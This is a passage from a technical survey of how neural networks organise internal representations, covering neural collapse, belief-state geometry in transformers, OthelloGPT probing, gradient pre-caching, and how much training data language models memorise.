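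However, the proof requires representations with at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. The small transformer had 128 dimensions for 104 words, but practical models have far more words than dimensions. The proof also assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss, and the loss of large language models stays well above that minimum.

### Broad distinctions come first

Support sets may also explain the order in which a model learns distinctions. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) applies singular value decomposition to the same centred table of contexts and words. This splits the table into a sum of separate patterns. Each pattern gives a weight to every word and context, and has a singular value that measures its strength. The full list of singular values is the table's spectrum.

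The four-word table has two patterns. The stronger one separates "milk" and "juice" from "rice" and "bread", and contexts A and B from D, with a singular value of $\sqrt 3 \approx 1.73$. The weaker one comes from context C alone and separates "milk" and "rice" from "juice" and "bread", with a singular value of 1. In a simplified model that starts from very small parameters, each pattern appears rather suddenly, after a time proportional to $1/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is its singular value. The model would therefore learn the difference between drinks and food first, and take about 1.7 times as long to learn the other pattern.

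The proof of this timing uses squared error instead of cross-entropy, but a small transformer learned in the same order. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained it on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". It distinguished animals from plants by pass 20 through the data, and learned finer groups, such as organisms that live in water, between passes 40 and 200.

Single patterns in larger collections of text were usually hard to interpret, but combinations of five to seven patterns picked out recognisable groups, such as past-tense verbs and proper names. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also found recognisable groups of words in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The full table for GPT-2's training text was too big to analyse, so they looked for patterns in the model's parameters and representations instead. That doesn't test whether the groups came from the table.

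### Measuring collapse in language models

Wu and Papyan (2024) point out in *Linguistic Collapse* that language modelling violates all four of the usual conditions for neural collapse. There are too many classes to space equally, some tokens are far more common than others, training stops early, and the same context can have different next tokens. For example, more than half of the sequences in TinyStories begin "Once upon a time", but a comma comes next in only three quarters of those. If each class consists of the contexts before a particular token, this context belongs to several classes. The network gives it a single representation, so the classes cannot fully separate.

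Wu and Papyan trained transformers of 30 sizes on TinyStories, with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters and 29,233 token classes. Larger models and models trained for longer had less variation within classes, relative to the distance between class means. The means also spread more evenly over a sphere, but unlike in image classifiers, they did not line up with the weights of the final step. The researchers also trained 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of the training data. Variation within classes accounted for 19% of the differences in loss on held-out text, just enough to be statistically significant, and the evenness of the spread accounted for 49%.

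The finding about variation within classes is less secure than it looks. The standard measure divides this variation by the squared distance between class means. Wu and Papyan divide by the squared distance a second time, to emphasise classes that are easy to confuse. As a result, doubling the length of every representation cuts their measure to a quarter, even though the grouping has not changed. Class means did grow longer with width and training, which may explain part of the apparent collapse. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that the same extra division produced a spurious trend with model size in an earlier version of that paper.

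Abrahao avoids the problem by measuring shares of the total variance. In 13 of 14 pretrained models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, 79–91% of the variance in the next-to-last layer was between contexts with the *same* next token. Differences between ten broad categories of token made up only 4–12%. In the exception, GPT-2 XL, the shares were 69% and 28%. The shares showed no consistent trend with model size.

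These models could merge contexts that call for the same probabilities across all possible next tokens, though they clearly do not merge all contexts that have the same next token. "The boy drank the" and "The cook boiled the" can both come before "milk", but they call for different predictions, so even a model that grouped contexts perfectly by these probabilities would keep them apart.

### Long contexts almost never repeat

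Support sets can explain similarity only if contexts share next words, and in real training text they mostly do not. A context of several hundred words almost certainly occurs only once, with one next token, so its training target is a one-hot label and its support set has a single member.

Suppose each context in the table above occurred only once, with A followed by "milk", B by "juice", C by "rice" and D by "bread". The formula then gives every pair a cosine of $-1/3$, so A is no closer to B than to D. This is ordinary neural collapse, with each context's next token as its label.

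Language models learn more than that. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) give the example "Mary broke the", after which a model favours words for rigid, medium-sized, inanimate things. They ask how gradient descent finds such categories when almost every target is one-hot, and study the question using three artificial languages in which every input has exactly one label.

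### Colours, shapes and eight labels

The first language has two colours and four shapes, which combine into eight labels such as RED_CIRCLE. Each of the 800 inputs has three tokens: a unique ID number, a shade such as DARK_RED, and a variety of shape such as SMALL_CIRCLE. Each colour and each shape has three variants. The network never receives the token "red", and its training targets make RED_CIRCLE no more similar to RED_SQUARE than to BLUE_STAR.

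The researchers trained transformers with 1 to 8 layers and 4 to 64 dimensions for 10,000 passes through the data. At each stage, they took the inner product of the last-layer representations for every pair of inputs and correlated the resulting 800 × 800 matrix with two ideal matrices. Each entry in the first is the number of attributes the two inputs share, while each entry in the second shows only whether their labels match.

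| Pair of inputs | Shared-attribute matrix | Label-only matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle and another red circle | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle and red square | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle and blue circle | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle and blue star | 0 | 0 |

The correlation with the shared-attribute matrix rose quickly, to nearly 1 in some models, then fell. The correlation with the label-only matrix rose throughout training. By about pass 30, red circles were nearer to red squares than to blue stars in the largest model, but most of that difference had disappeared by pass 10,000. Both phases were more pronounced in larger models, so the early grouping was not caused by the networks being too small to keep the labels apart.

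The two ideal matrices have a correlation of 0.71 because inputs with the same label share both attributes. Even a completely collapsed network would therefore score 0.71 on shared attributes. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pairs with different labels to account for this, and found the same rise and fall.

Both inputs and responses contribute to the early grouping. The tokens DARK_RED and LIGHT_RED are unrelated, so the network can learn to group them only because they lead to the same labels. The labels RED_CIRCLE and RED_SQUARE are also unrelated, so the network groups inputs with those labels because they contain the same colour tokens.

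A simpler model shows how this happens. It adds up a vector for each token in the input, scales the sum to length 1 and compares it with the eight labels. In this version the tokens are just "red", "circle" and so on, plus the IDs. Let $B$ be the table of which attributes each label has, $W$ the matrix of label directions and $m$ the number of inputs per label. Zhao and colleagues prove that, from a suitable random start, the first step of gradient descent moves the representations approximately in proportion to

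$$W(I + mB^\top B)$$

Each entry of $B^\top B$ counts the attributes that two labels share. With five inputs per label, a red circle moves 11 units towards its own label, 5 towards each of the other three red labels, 5 towards blue circle and none towards the rest. The vector for "red" is part of every red input, so each red example moves all the other red examples.

The later phase is possible because each input has its own ID token, so with enough training the network can place every input independently. If training reaches the best possible solution, only the labels determine the geometry. Without scaling the sum to length 1, however, the grouping by attributes lasts to the end of training.

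### Two languages with grammar

In the second language, the inputs resemble sentences with a subject, a verb and up to three adjectives before each noun. The network must predict the object. Subjects and verbs each belong to one of ten hidden classes, and the subject's class and the verb's class together determine the class of the object. Some verb classes are much more common than others. The 10,000 inputs have 100 labels. The representations again matched the hidden classes at first and then moved away from them, most strongly in wider models. At the end, representations of inputs with different labels were still somewhat similar, probably because the verb classes were not equally common.

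The third language has nested phrases marked by brackets. The last token must belong to the same category as an earlier token, and the sentence's tree structure determines which one, rather than a fixed position. With 2,000 inputs and 16 labels, grouping by category peaked later than in the other languages and was still faintly visible after 10,000 passes. Networks with 8 or 16 dimensions kept more of this grouping than wider ones.

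Collapse onto labels has a different meaning in this third language. A colour and a shape fully determine the label, so a network that groups coloured shapes by label has learned the right rule. The bracket grammar determines only the category of the last token. Contexts that call for the same category have the same possible next tokens, although each training example shows only one. If the response is the set of tokens that could follow, the early grouping by category is therefore grouping by response class. A network that splits a category by which token did follow is memorising chance details of the training data.

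### Where real training stops

The label-only geometry took thousands of passes through the same examples to appear, whereas large language models usually see most of their training text only once or a few times. Their training may therefore end while contexts are still grouped by what *could* follow. Zhao and colleagues are cautious about this, because fresh data might change the early phase as well as the late one. The same few opening words also recur with different continuations, and nobody knows how much these short contexts help with long ones.

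Contexts can also repeat in meaning without repeating word for word. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) uses an artificial language with 48 tokens in 16 groups of three synonyms. It has 110,592 possible three-token contexts, but only 4,096 distinct meanings. In 500,000 training examples, each exact context occurs about 4.5 times on average, and each meaning about 122 times. A network that has begun to treat synonyms alike therefore gets far more evidence about what can follow each context.

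Saved copies of real models from different points in training allow a more direct test. In the Pythia family of language models, Abrahao found that the share of variance between broad categories of next token peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps. It fell to 5–7% by the middle of training, then grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes. A second family, OLMo-2, followed a similar path. The artificial languages showed a similar early peak and decline, but not the partial recovery. As the category share fell in the real models, the variance among contexts with the same next token grew, so these models were not moving toward the label-only end state. In the artificial languages, inputs with the same label drew together.

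Abrahao argues that they cannot reach it, because choosing a word within a category depends on context. For a category of two words, the spread $D$ of the representations (their average squared distance from their mean) must satisfy

$$D \ge \frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I$$

Here $\bar q$ is the average probability of the first word, given that one of the two comes next. $I$ is the information the context gives about which of them comes next, and $R$ limits how far apart the two words' weights in the final step can be. If context makes no difference to the choice, $I$ is zero and the representations can merge completely. Otherwise some spread must remain. In 286 pairs of words from four models, Abrahao measured how much the gap between the two words' scores varied with context, the quantity the proof limits most directly. The median was 21 times the minimum set by the proof, so the need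 to choose the right word rules out complete merging but explains only a small part of the variation.

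## The view that networks keep more about an input than the answer needs

Inputs that call for the same response differ in other ways, and networks often preserve those differences in their representations. The extra information may have no use in an image classifier, but in a model that reads sequences, information that doesn't help predict the next token may be essential for predicting a later one, so training can favor keeping it.

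### Ten classes from five labels

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the classes in pairs: airplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a common image classifier, ResNet-18, on the five merged labels. If the network's representations depended only on the response an image calls for, airplanes and dogs would end up at the same point.

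By the usual measures, the network's representations collapsed to five clusters, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. To find out how cleanly these separated, Yang and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to divide each merged class in two, based only on the last-layer representations. They then trained a linear classifier on the same representations, using the ten resulting groups as labels. It sorted held-out photographs into the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The only information this procedure used about the original classes was how many each merged label covered and, at the end, which matching of groups to class names fit best. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

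The original classes appeared early in training, and the merged labels dominated later. Similarly, in the artificial languages of Zhao and colleagues, grouping by attributes came before grouping by label. When Yang and colleagues randomly split each class into two labels, making twenty, the original classes again appeared first, as ten clusters, and traces of those clusters remained at the end.

How much structure a network keeps within a class depends on how different the inputs are. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes in twenty natural groups, such as aquatic mammals. In a network trained on the group labels, bicycles mixed with motorcycles but stayed apart from buses and trains, and crabs mixed with lobsters. In a network trained on random groupings of the hundred classes, the classes under each label separated much better.

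The proof that same-label representations should merge treats each representation as a free variable, so it doesn't account for differences between inputs with the same label. In a real network, similar inputs tend to get similar representations because the same parameters process both. Yang and colleagues proved that a simple network with one hidden layer keeps two clusters of inputs apart even when they have the same label. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) reports that, in another simple case, the input data make same-label representations converge to a line through the origin instead of a point.

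Yang and colleagues found the effect in two families of classifier, ResNet and DenseNet, but not in a third, VGG, and its strength varied with the training settings. The task also didn't require the network to distinguish an airplane from a dog, since both had the same label. The clusters may reflect information left over from the input that the final step does not use.

### Belief states

For a network that reads a sequence, there is a standard definition of everything worth keeping. Let $X_{1:t}$ be the tokens so far and $X_{t+1:T}$ the tokens still to come. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, define a *belief state* as a summary $b_t = g(X_{1:t})$ such that

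$$\mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid b_t] = \mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid X_{1:t}]$$

for every bounded function $f$ of the future. In other words, once the summary is available, the full history adds nothing to any prediction. "Belief" is a technical term here and does not imply that a network believes anything.

Taken literally, the definition of a belief state includes the complete string of past tokens and any representation from which that string could be recovered. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a standard transformer almost surely gives every prompt a different final representation, so nearly all transformers meet this definition. It is more useful to test whether a network holds a *compact* belief state in a form that a simple probe can read.

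Researchers usually test this with a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the tokens has to infer the current state. The observer's belief is a list of probabilities, $\eta$, with one entry per hidden state. After token $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

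The entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that the process, starting in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. Multiplying the numerator by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, adds up its entries, so dividing by this sum makes the new probabilities sum to one.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. A process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats this cycle forever. Its hidden states are the three points in the cycle. An observer who doesn't know where in the cycle the process starts gives each state a probability of one third. The table shows the observer's beliefs after two short strings.

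| Tokens seen | Next is the 0 | Next is the 1 | Next is the random bit | Chance the next token is 0 | Chance the one after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three rows give the same next-token prediction, so the next-token partition groups them together. But the beliefs differ, and so do the predictions for the token after that.

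### Transformers trained on hidden Markov processes

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on tokens from two processes and looked for the beliefs in their representations. The first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's 64-number final representation to the correct belief for each input, and the map's outputs reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map sent every input to the centre of the triangle. The fit improved steadily over training.

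However, Mess3 beliefs that lie far apart also give different next-token predictions, so a network that tracked only those predictions could produce this result. The second process can distinguish tracking beliefs from tracking only predictions, because many of its 36 belief states share a next-token prediction. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second but is needed to predict the third.

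The researchers could again read the beliefs from the network, and the distances between them there closely matched the correct distances ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match). Differences in next-token predictions matched the network's distances much less well (0.31). The researchers had fitted the linear map to the beliefs, so the comparison favours beliefs. It shows that the network preserved distinctions beyond those needed for the next token, but not that these distinctions dominate its representations. No single layer held all of these distinctions, and the map worked only when the researchers joined the representations from every layer. The final layer alone did badly, as one would expect if it needs only enough information to choose the next token.

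On the five-position line, a recurrent network had to preserve differences that would matter only later, whereas a transformer could look back at the earlier moves. Likewise, a recurrent network with the lowest possible loss must carry a full belief state, but Teoh and colleagues note that next-token training alone does not guarantee one in a transformer's final layer. They add a second training task, in which a small extra network predicts the transformer's next representation from its current one and the next token, and prove that success at both tasks guarantees a belief state. Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the three-bit process perfectly even though the beliefs in it are not linearly readable, so the linear form comes from training rather than from the task.

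Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a transformer with one layer computes the beliefs for Mess3. Bayes' rule works through a string one token at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism combines all the earlier tokens at once in a weighted sum. The network's attention computes approximately

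$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d \mid Z_s = z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big]$$

where $S_d$ is the hidden state at the current position $d$ and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. The sum starts from the belief of an observer who has seen nothing, then adds a separate correction for each token. Older tokens reveal less about the present, so their corrections shrink. For one version of Mess3, the theory predicts that each further step back should cut a token's weight to 55% of what it was, and the trained network's weights closely matched. The sum leaves out how pieces of evidence interact, so at this stage the representations form a different fractal from the correct one. The rest of the layer then turns it into a close match for the true beliefs.

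*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports belief geometry in recurrent networks as well as transformers.

Representing beliefs about several things at once could take many dimensions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five independent processes in parallel, each with a three-dimensional space of hidden states, and combined their outputs into single numbered tokens. A joint belief about all five varies in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs need only $5 \times 2 = 10$. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the transformer's representations, although many more were available. In another experiment, they randomly replaced some tokens, which linked the five beliefs, so representing them separately lost information. The networks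 still learned the ten-dimensional arrangement first, and expanded it only later if the noise was strong. In these processes each belief corresponds to exactly one next-token prediction, so the experiments show how a network arranges its information, but do not show that it keeps more than it needs to predict the next token.

### How much of this is learned

A probe may succeed because the information was already easy to get from the input. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, tested for this by running the same probes on untrained networks, and on the last four tokens with no network at all. The data came from three hidden Markov models, each with four states and six tokens. All three had the same transitions between states, but the tokens revealed the current state clearly in one, moderately in another and poorly in the third. All 15 trained transformers predicted almost as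 well as an ideal observer.

The table gives the average error of the beliefs the probes recovered, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

| How well tokens reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Poorly | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

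Probes on trained networks explained 78–93% of the variance in the beliefs, but probes on untrained networks explained nearly the same amount. In these processes the last few tokens nearly determine the belief, and even an untrained transformer's representations carry information about recent tokens.

In a stricter test, Abdullah X used an algorithm to sort the representations into four clusters, then estimated the hidden transitions from how often a sequence moved from one cluster to another. With moderately revealing tokens, training reduced the error from 0.271 to 0.221, compared with 0.355 for shuffled clusters. With clearly revealing tokens, trained and untrained networks did about equally well (errors of 0.114 and 0.120), and with poorly revealing tokens neither beat chance.

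Interventions gave similar results. Replacing a representation with one from a different cluster changed the output more than replacing it with one from the same cluster. The difference was 0.227 when tokens revealed the state clearly, 0.072 when they revealed it moderately and 0.002 when they revealed it poorly. The trained networks therefore used information that the clusters captured, at least in the first two cases.

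These controls show that being able to read a belief from a network with a probe is weak evidence of learning unless someone has tried the same probe on an untrained network. They do not overturn the 2024 results, because in that work the fit improved during training and the fractal is a much more detailed target than four clusters.

All these processes are tiny compared with a language. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, came closer to real language by hiding a known process in ordinary prose. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea shifted its internal representations in one of eight unrelated directions, which slightly changed its choice of words. The process ordered the eight directions in a ring. At each token it had a 95% chance of keeping the current direction, and otherwise it switched to one next to it in the ring. Jerpelea then trained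 a new transformer on the text alone.

A linear probe on this transformer recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.49. The probe picked the correct setting 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer, which was given the exact effect of each setting on the first model's word probabilities. A probe on a second transformer, trained on text in which the process could jump from any setting to any other, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents. So most of the score came from recognising a setting by its effect on recent words, and the remaining 0.08 came from learning how the settings follow one another.

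The networks differed more clearly in how they arranged the eight settings. Jerpelea averaged the representations for each setting, using only text before the first switch so that no previous setting could affect them. Of the 2,520 possible orders of eight settings around a ring, the true order fitted the first network's averages best, but it did not stand out in the second network. Neighbouring settings had nothing in common except that each was likely to lead to the other, so the first network had placed them together because of what tended to come next.

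Researchers don't know the hidden variables of real language in advance, so they have to search for them. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose combined activity traces a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Levinson tested whether a position inside the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five of 13 candidate groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. When Levinson intervened on one of the five, which seemed to track grammatical person, the model's text also changed in the expected way. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. It also concerns only next-token predictions, so it could not show whether the model keeps more information about an input than those predictions require.

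### A board inside a list of moves

The hidden situation in a board game is richer than in a four-state process but still known exactly. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves does not directly show which colour is on each square.

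OthelloGPT is a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, in which each token names the square of one move. The training data contain no pictures of the board and no rules. In 2023, Kenneth Li and others reported that probes could recover the contents of the board from the model's activations, and Neel Nanda and others then found that linear probes were enough.

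In Othello, the next legal moves depend on only part of the board. A disc deep inside a block of its own colour may have no effect on them, though it could matter ten moves later. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call a feature useless for next-token prediction if a perfect predictor could do without it at that point. They trained a transformer on random Othello games and found that linear probes recovered even the useless squares better than chance. But the probes were less accurate on these squares than on the useful ones at every layer, and the gap grew in the deeper layers.

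### Why useless features arise

Rofin and colleagues explain this by tracing how prediction errors change the parameters. Take the representation at one position in a sequence and one layer. The gradient, which determines each training step, splits exactly into three parts:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{shared}}$$

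- The *direct* part comes from the prediction of the very next token and passes through this representation. It can only favour features that help with that token.
- The *pre-cached* part comes from predictions at later positions, which use attention to read this representation. It favours features that will be useful later.
- The *shared* part does not pass through this representation at all. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so when training builds a feature where it is useful, the feature also appears where it is not.

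Two toy tasks let the researchers switch off the last two parts. In the first, the network reads random tokens, then tokens drawn from whichever were most frequent among them. In the second, the later tokens are those that most often came right after the token "A". Nothing helps predict the next token during the random half, so the running count of the most frequent token (in the first task) and whether the previous token was "A" (in the second) are useless until the second half begins.

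The researchers removed pre-caching by blocking the gradients that run from later predictions back to earlier positions, and removed sharing by giving the two halves of the sequence separate parameters. Probes recovered the useless features least accurately when both were removed, and more accurately when either was restored. The second task was impossible to learn without pre-caching, even with shared parameters. It takes one step of attention to mark the tokens that follow "A" and another to count them, and no training signal rewards the first step when pre-caching is blocked.

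For Othello, Rofin and colleagues retrained the network from the same random start, with the games in the same order. At each step, they measured how far each part of the gradient moved the network's encoding of a square towards its final form. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals over training. A positive total means that part of the gradient helped to build the encoding.

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
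|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that do not affect the next moves, the interval for the direct contribution includes zero, as the theory predicts. Pre-caching contributes a little to how the network encodes them, and sharing apparently contributes more. So the network encodes these squares mostly because the same parameters have to work out the board at other points in the game, when the squares do matter. Useful squares also get the direct contribution, which explains why the network encodes them better. Rofin and colleagues also use this to explain why OthelloGPT tended to confuse boards with the same legal next moves in the tests of Vafa and colleagues.

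Transformers use pre-caching on ordinary text too. On TinyStories, small transformers had a loss of 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with pre-caching blocked. But probes for parts of speech and other simple grammatical features did about equally well in both, so training to predict only the next word is enough for a model to learn those features. Of the features the researchers examined, only a passage's position in the story depended noticeably on pre-caching.

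### The whole future as the response

Defenders of the response-class view can accept nearly all the evidence from sequence models, because a belief state can itself be defined by a response. Let the response to a history be the probabilities of everything that could follow it. Two histories then belong to the same response class when

$$x \sim x' \iff P(\text{future} \mid x) = P(\text{future} \mid x')$$

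*Quantum-Enhanced Inference of Conditional Future Probabilities with Reduced Memory Cost* (2026) uses this relation to define *causal states*, the smallest set of states that a non-quantum model needs to predict a process perfectly. *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states* (2026) traces causal states to a 1989 paper by James Crutchfield and Karl Young and lists about a dozen independent reinventions of similar ideas. Causal states are the probabilistic version of the Nerode classes on the five-position line, which group strings together if the same continuations are allowed after each.

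This reply is substantive because the future also determines which hidden states a network can learn about. Shai and colleagues (2024) note that infinitely many hidden Markov models generate exactly the same strings. In the process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, suppose the random step had two hidden versions, chosen by a coin toss, that behaved identically. The process would then have four states instead of three, but no string could reveal which version was in use and no prediction would depend on it, so a network trained on the strings could not learn to tell the versions apart. It can learn only hidden structure that affects some later token.

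The three gradient routes also support the reply, because each begins with an error in predicting some token. Even when a square on the Othello board doesn't help with the current response, the network represents it because it helps with one elsewhere.

The reply does not apply to the merged photographs. A classifier takes one picture and gives one label, and no later response depends on whether the picture showed an airplane or a dog. Yang and colleagues' networks still represented airplanes and dogs differently, so some structure in representations comes from the inputs rather than from any response the network has to give.

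For sequences, the two sides can still disagree about how much of the future counts as the response. A network that grouped histories by the next token alone would have much coarser classes than one that grouped them by the whole future, and the trained networks fall somewhere in between. OthelloGPT encodes the entire board but favours the squares that matter for the current move. In the three-bit process, the final layer had lost distinctions that the layers together preserved.

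A second disagreement is over whether "classes" is the right description. An equivalence relation specifies only whether two histories are the same or different. Mess3 has infinitely many belief states, and few if any strings share one exactly, so sorting its strings into classes would group almost none of them together. In the experiments on Mess3, strings with similar futures had representations that were close together. The classes also don't determine how a network arranges them. When five processes are independent, five separate beliefs in ten dimensions distinguish exactly the same histories as one joint belief in 242 dimensions, but a network with separate beliefs could learn something new about one process without disturbing the other four.

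It is also unsettled whether transformers merge histories that have the same future. A linear probe can read the same belief from two representations that are far apart, because it ignores differences in all but a few directions. A network could therefore pass all the probe tests above while keeping a separate representation for every string it has processed.

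## The view that networks store particular cases, and tests on unseen inputs

The memorisation view can explain any success on the training set, because a network that stores every training case can get those cases right without grouping them into classes. Evidence against this view has to come from inputs the network was not trained on. Networks can store particular cases, and for some inputs they may have to.

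### Labels chosen at random

The standard demonstration that networks can store particular cases uses random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave each CIFAR-10 training photograph a random label from the ten classes and trained ordinary image classifiers on the result. One of them, a version of the Inception network, matched all 50,000 random labels but was right on 9.78% of held-out photographs, about what guessing achieves. With the true labels, the same network also scored 100% on the training set, but it was right on 85.75% of held-out photographs. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs and a thousand possible labels, a network matched 95.20% of the random training labels.

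Zhang and colleagues also proved that a small network can fit any labels at all. For $n$ inputs of $d$ numbers each, it needs only $2n + d$ parameters:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(a \cdot x - b_j,\, 0)$$

The $d$ numbers in $a$ map each input to a different point on a line. The $n$ thresholds $b_j$ let the function bend once between each point and the next, and the $n$ weights $w_j$ set how sharply it bends, so the function can take any value at each point. For CIFAR-10, this construction needs about 103,000 parameters, while the Inception network had 1.6 million.

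Perfect accuracy on a training set is therefore no evidence of grouping. But random labels contain no pattern, so the experiment shows that networks can store individual cases, not whether they do so when a pattern exists. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and accuracy on held-out photographs fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. These networks had evidently learned the pattern in the correct labels and stored the random ones as exceptions.

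### Why rare cases may have to be stored

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that storing particular cases can be necessary for good accuracy on new inputs. Photographs labelled "bird" fall into many subgroups that differ in species, pose and lighting. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, so many have only one example in the training set. If the label of such an example can't be worked out from the rest of the data, the network must either store the example or get it wrong. Some of these examples are outliers that won't help with later inputs, while others come from subgroups that will appear again. One example is not enough to tell which is which, so the best policy is to store them all.

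The cost of not doing so can be calculated. A subgroup with frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once among $n$ training examples with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. The expected frequency of a subgroup that has appeared once is therefore

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

and each single example that the network fails to fit adds about this much to its error on new inputs. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training examples, where the $i$-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. Here $\tau_1$ is at least about $0.47/n$, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. With ten equally common labels, a network that guessed on those examples would get 90% of them wrong, which costs $0.9 \times 0.17 \times 0.47$, or about 7 percentage points of accuracy. The lowest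 possible error in this case is about 15%.

Feldman's definition of memorisation compares training runs with and without the example:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } x_i \mid \text{trained with } x_i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } x_i \mid \text{trained without } x_i]$$

A high value means that the network gets the example right only because that example was in the training set. The network may still have a rule that covers new inputs. In Feldman's theory, storing a rare example helps only because the network then gives the same label to new members of the example's subgroup. Such a network groups inputs, but into many small groups rather than whole response classes.

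Some indirect evidence comes from training methods that protect privacy by limiting the effect of any single example. Feldman cites networks trained this way that reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 99.2% for ordinary training, and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8%. These methods also add noise, which could lower accuracy by itself. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, arguing that stored rare cases can also help a network with new combinations of rare features.

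### How much language models store

Researchers have recovered passages of training text from language models, often by prompting them with the opening words. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that this isn't always proof of memorisation. A model that correctly completes "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" may have calculated the answer, and a suitable prompt can make a model produce almost any string. They instead measure how many bits a model saves in compressing a text, and subtract the bits saved by a reference model that captures the general patterns of the data.

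Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences, which have no general patterns, so anything a model stored about them was memorised. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so held $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. As the number of training sequences grew, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can hold about 5,100 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the bits stored per parameter only from 3.51 to 3.83.

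Other estimates are lower, partly because they measure different things. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier figure of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to an existing language model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports about 0.785 bits per parameter for tiny transformers trained on random labels.

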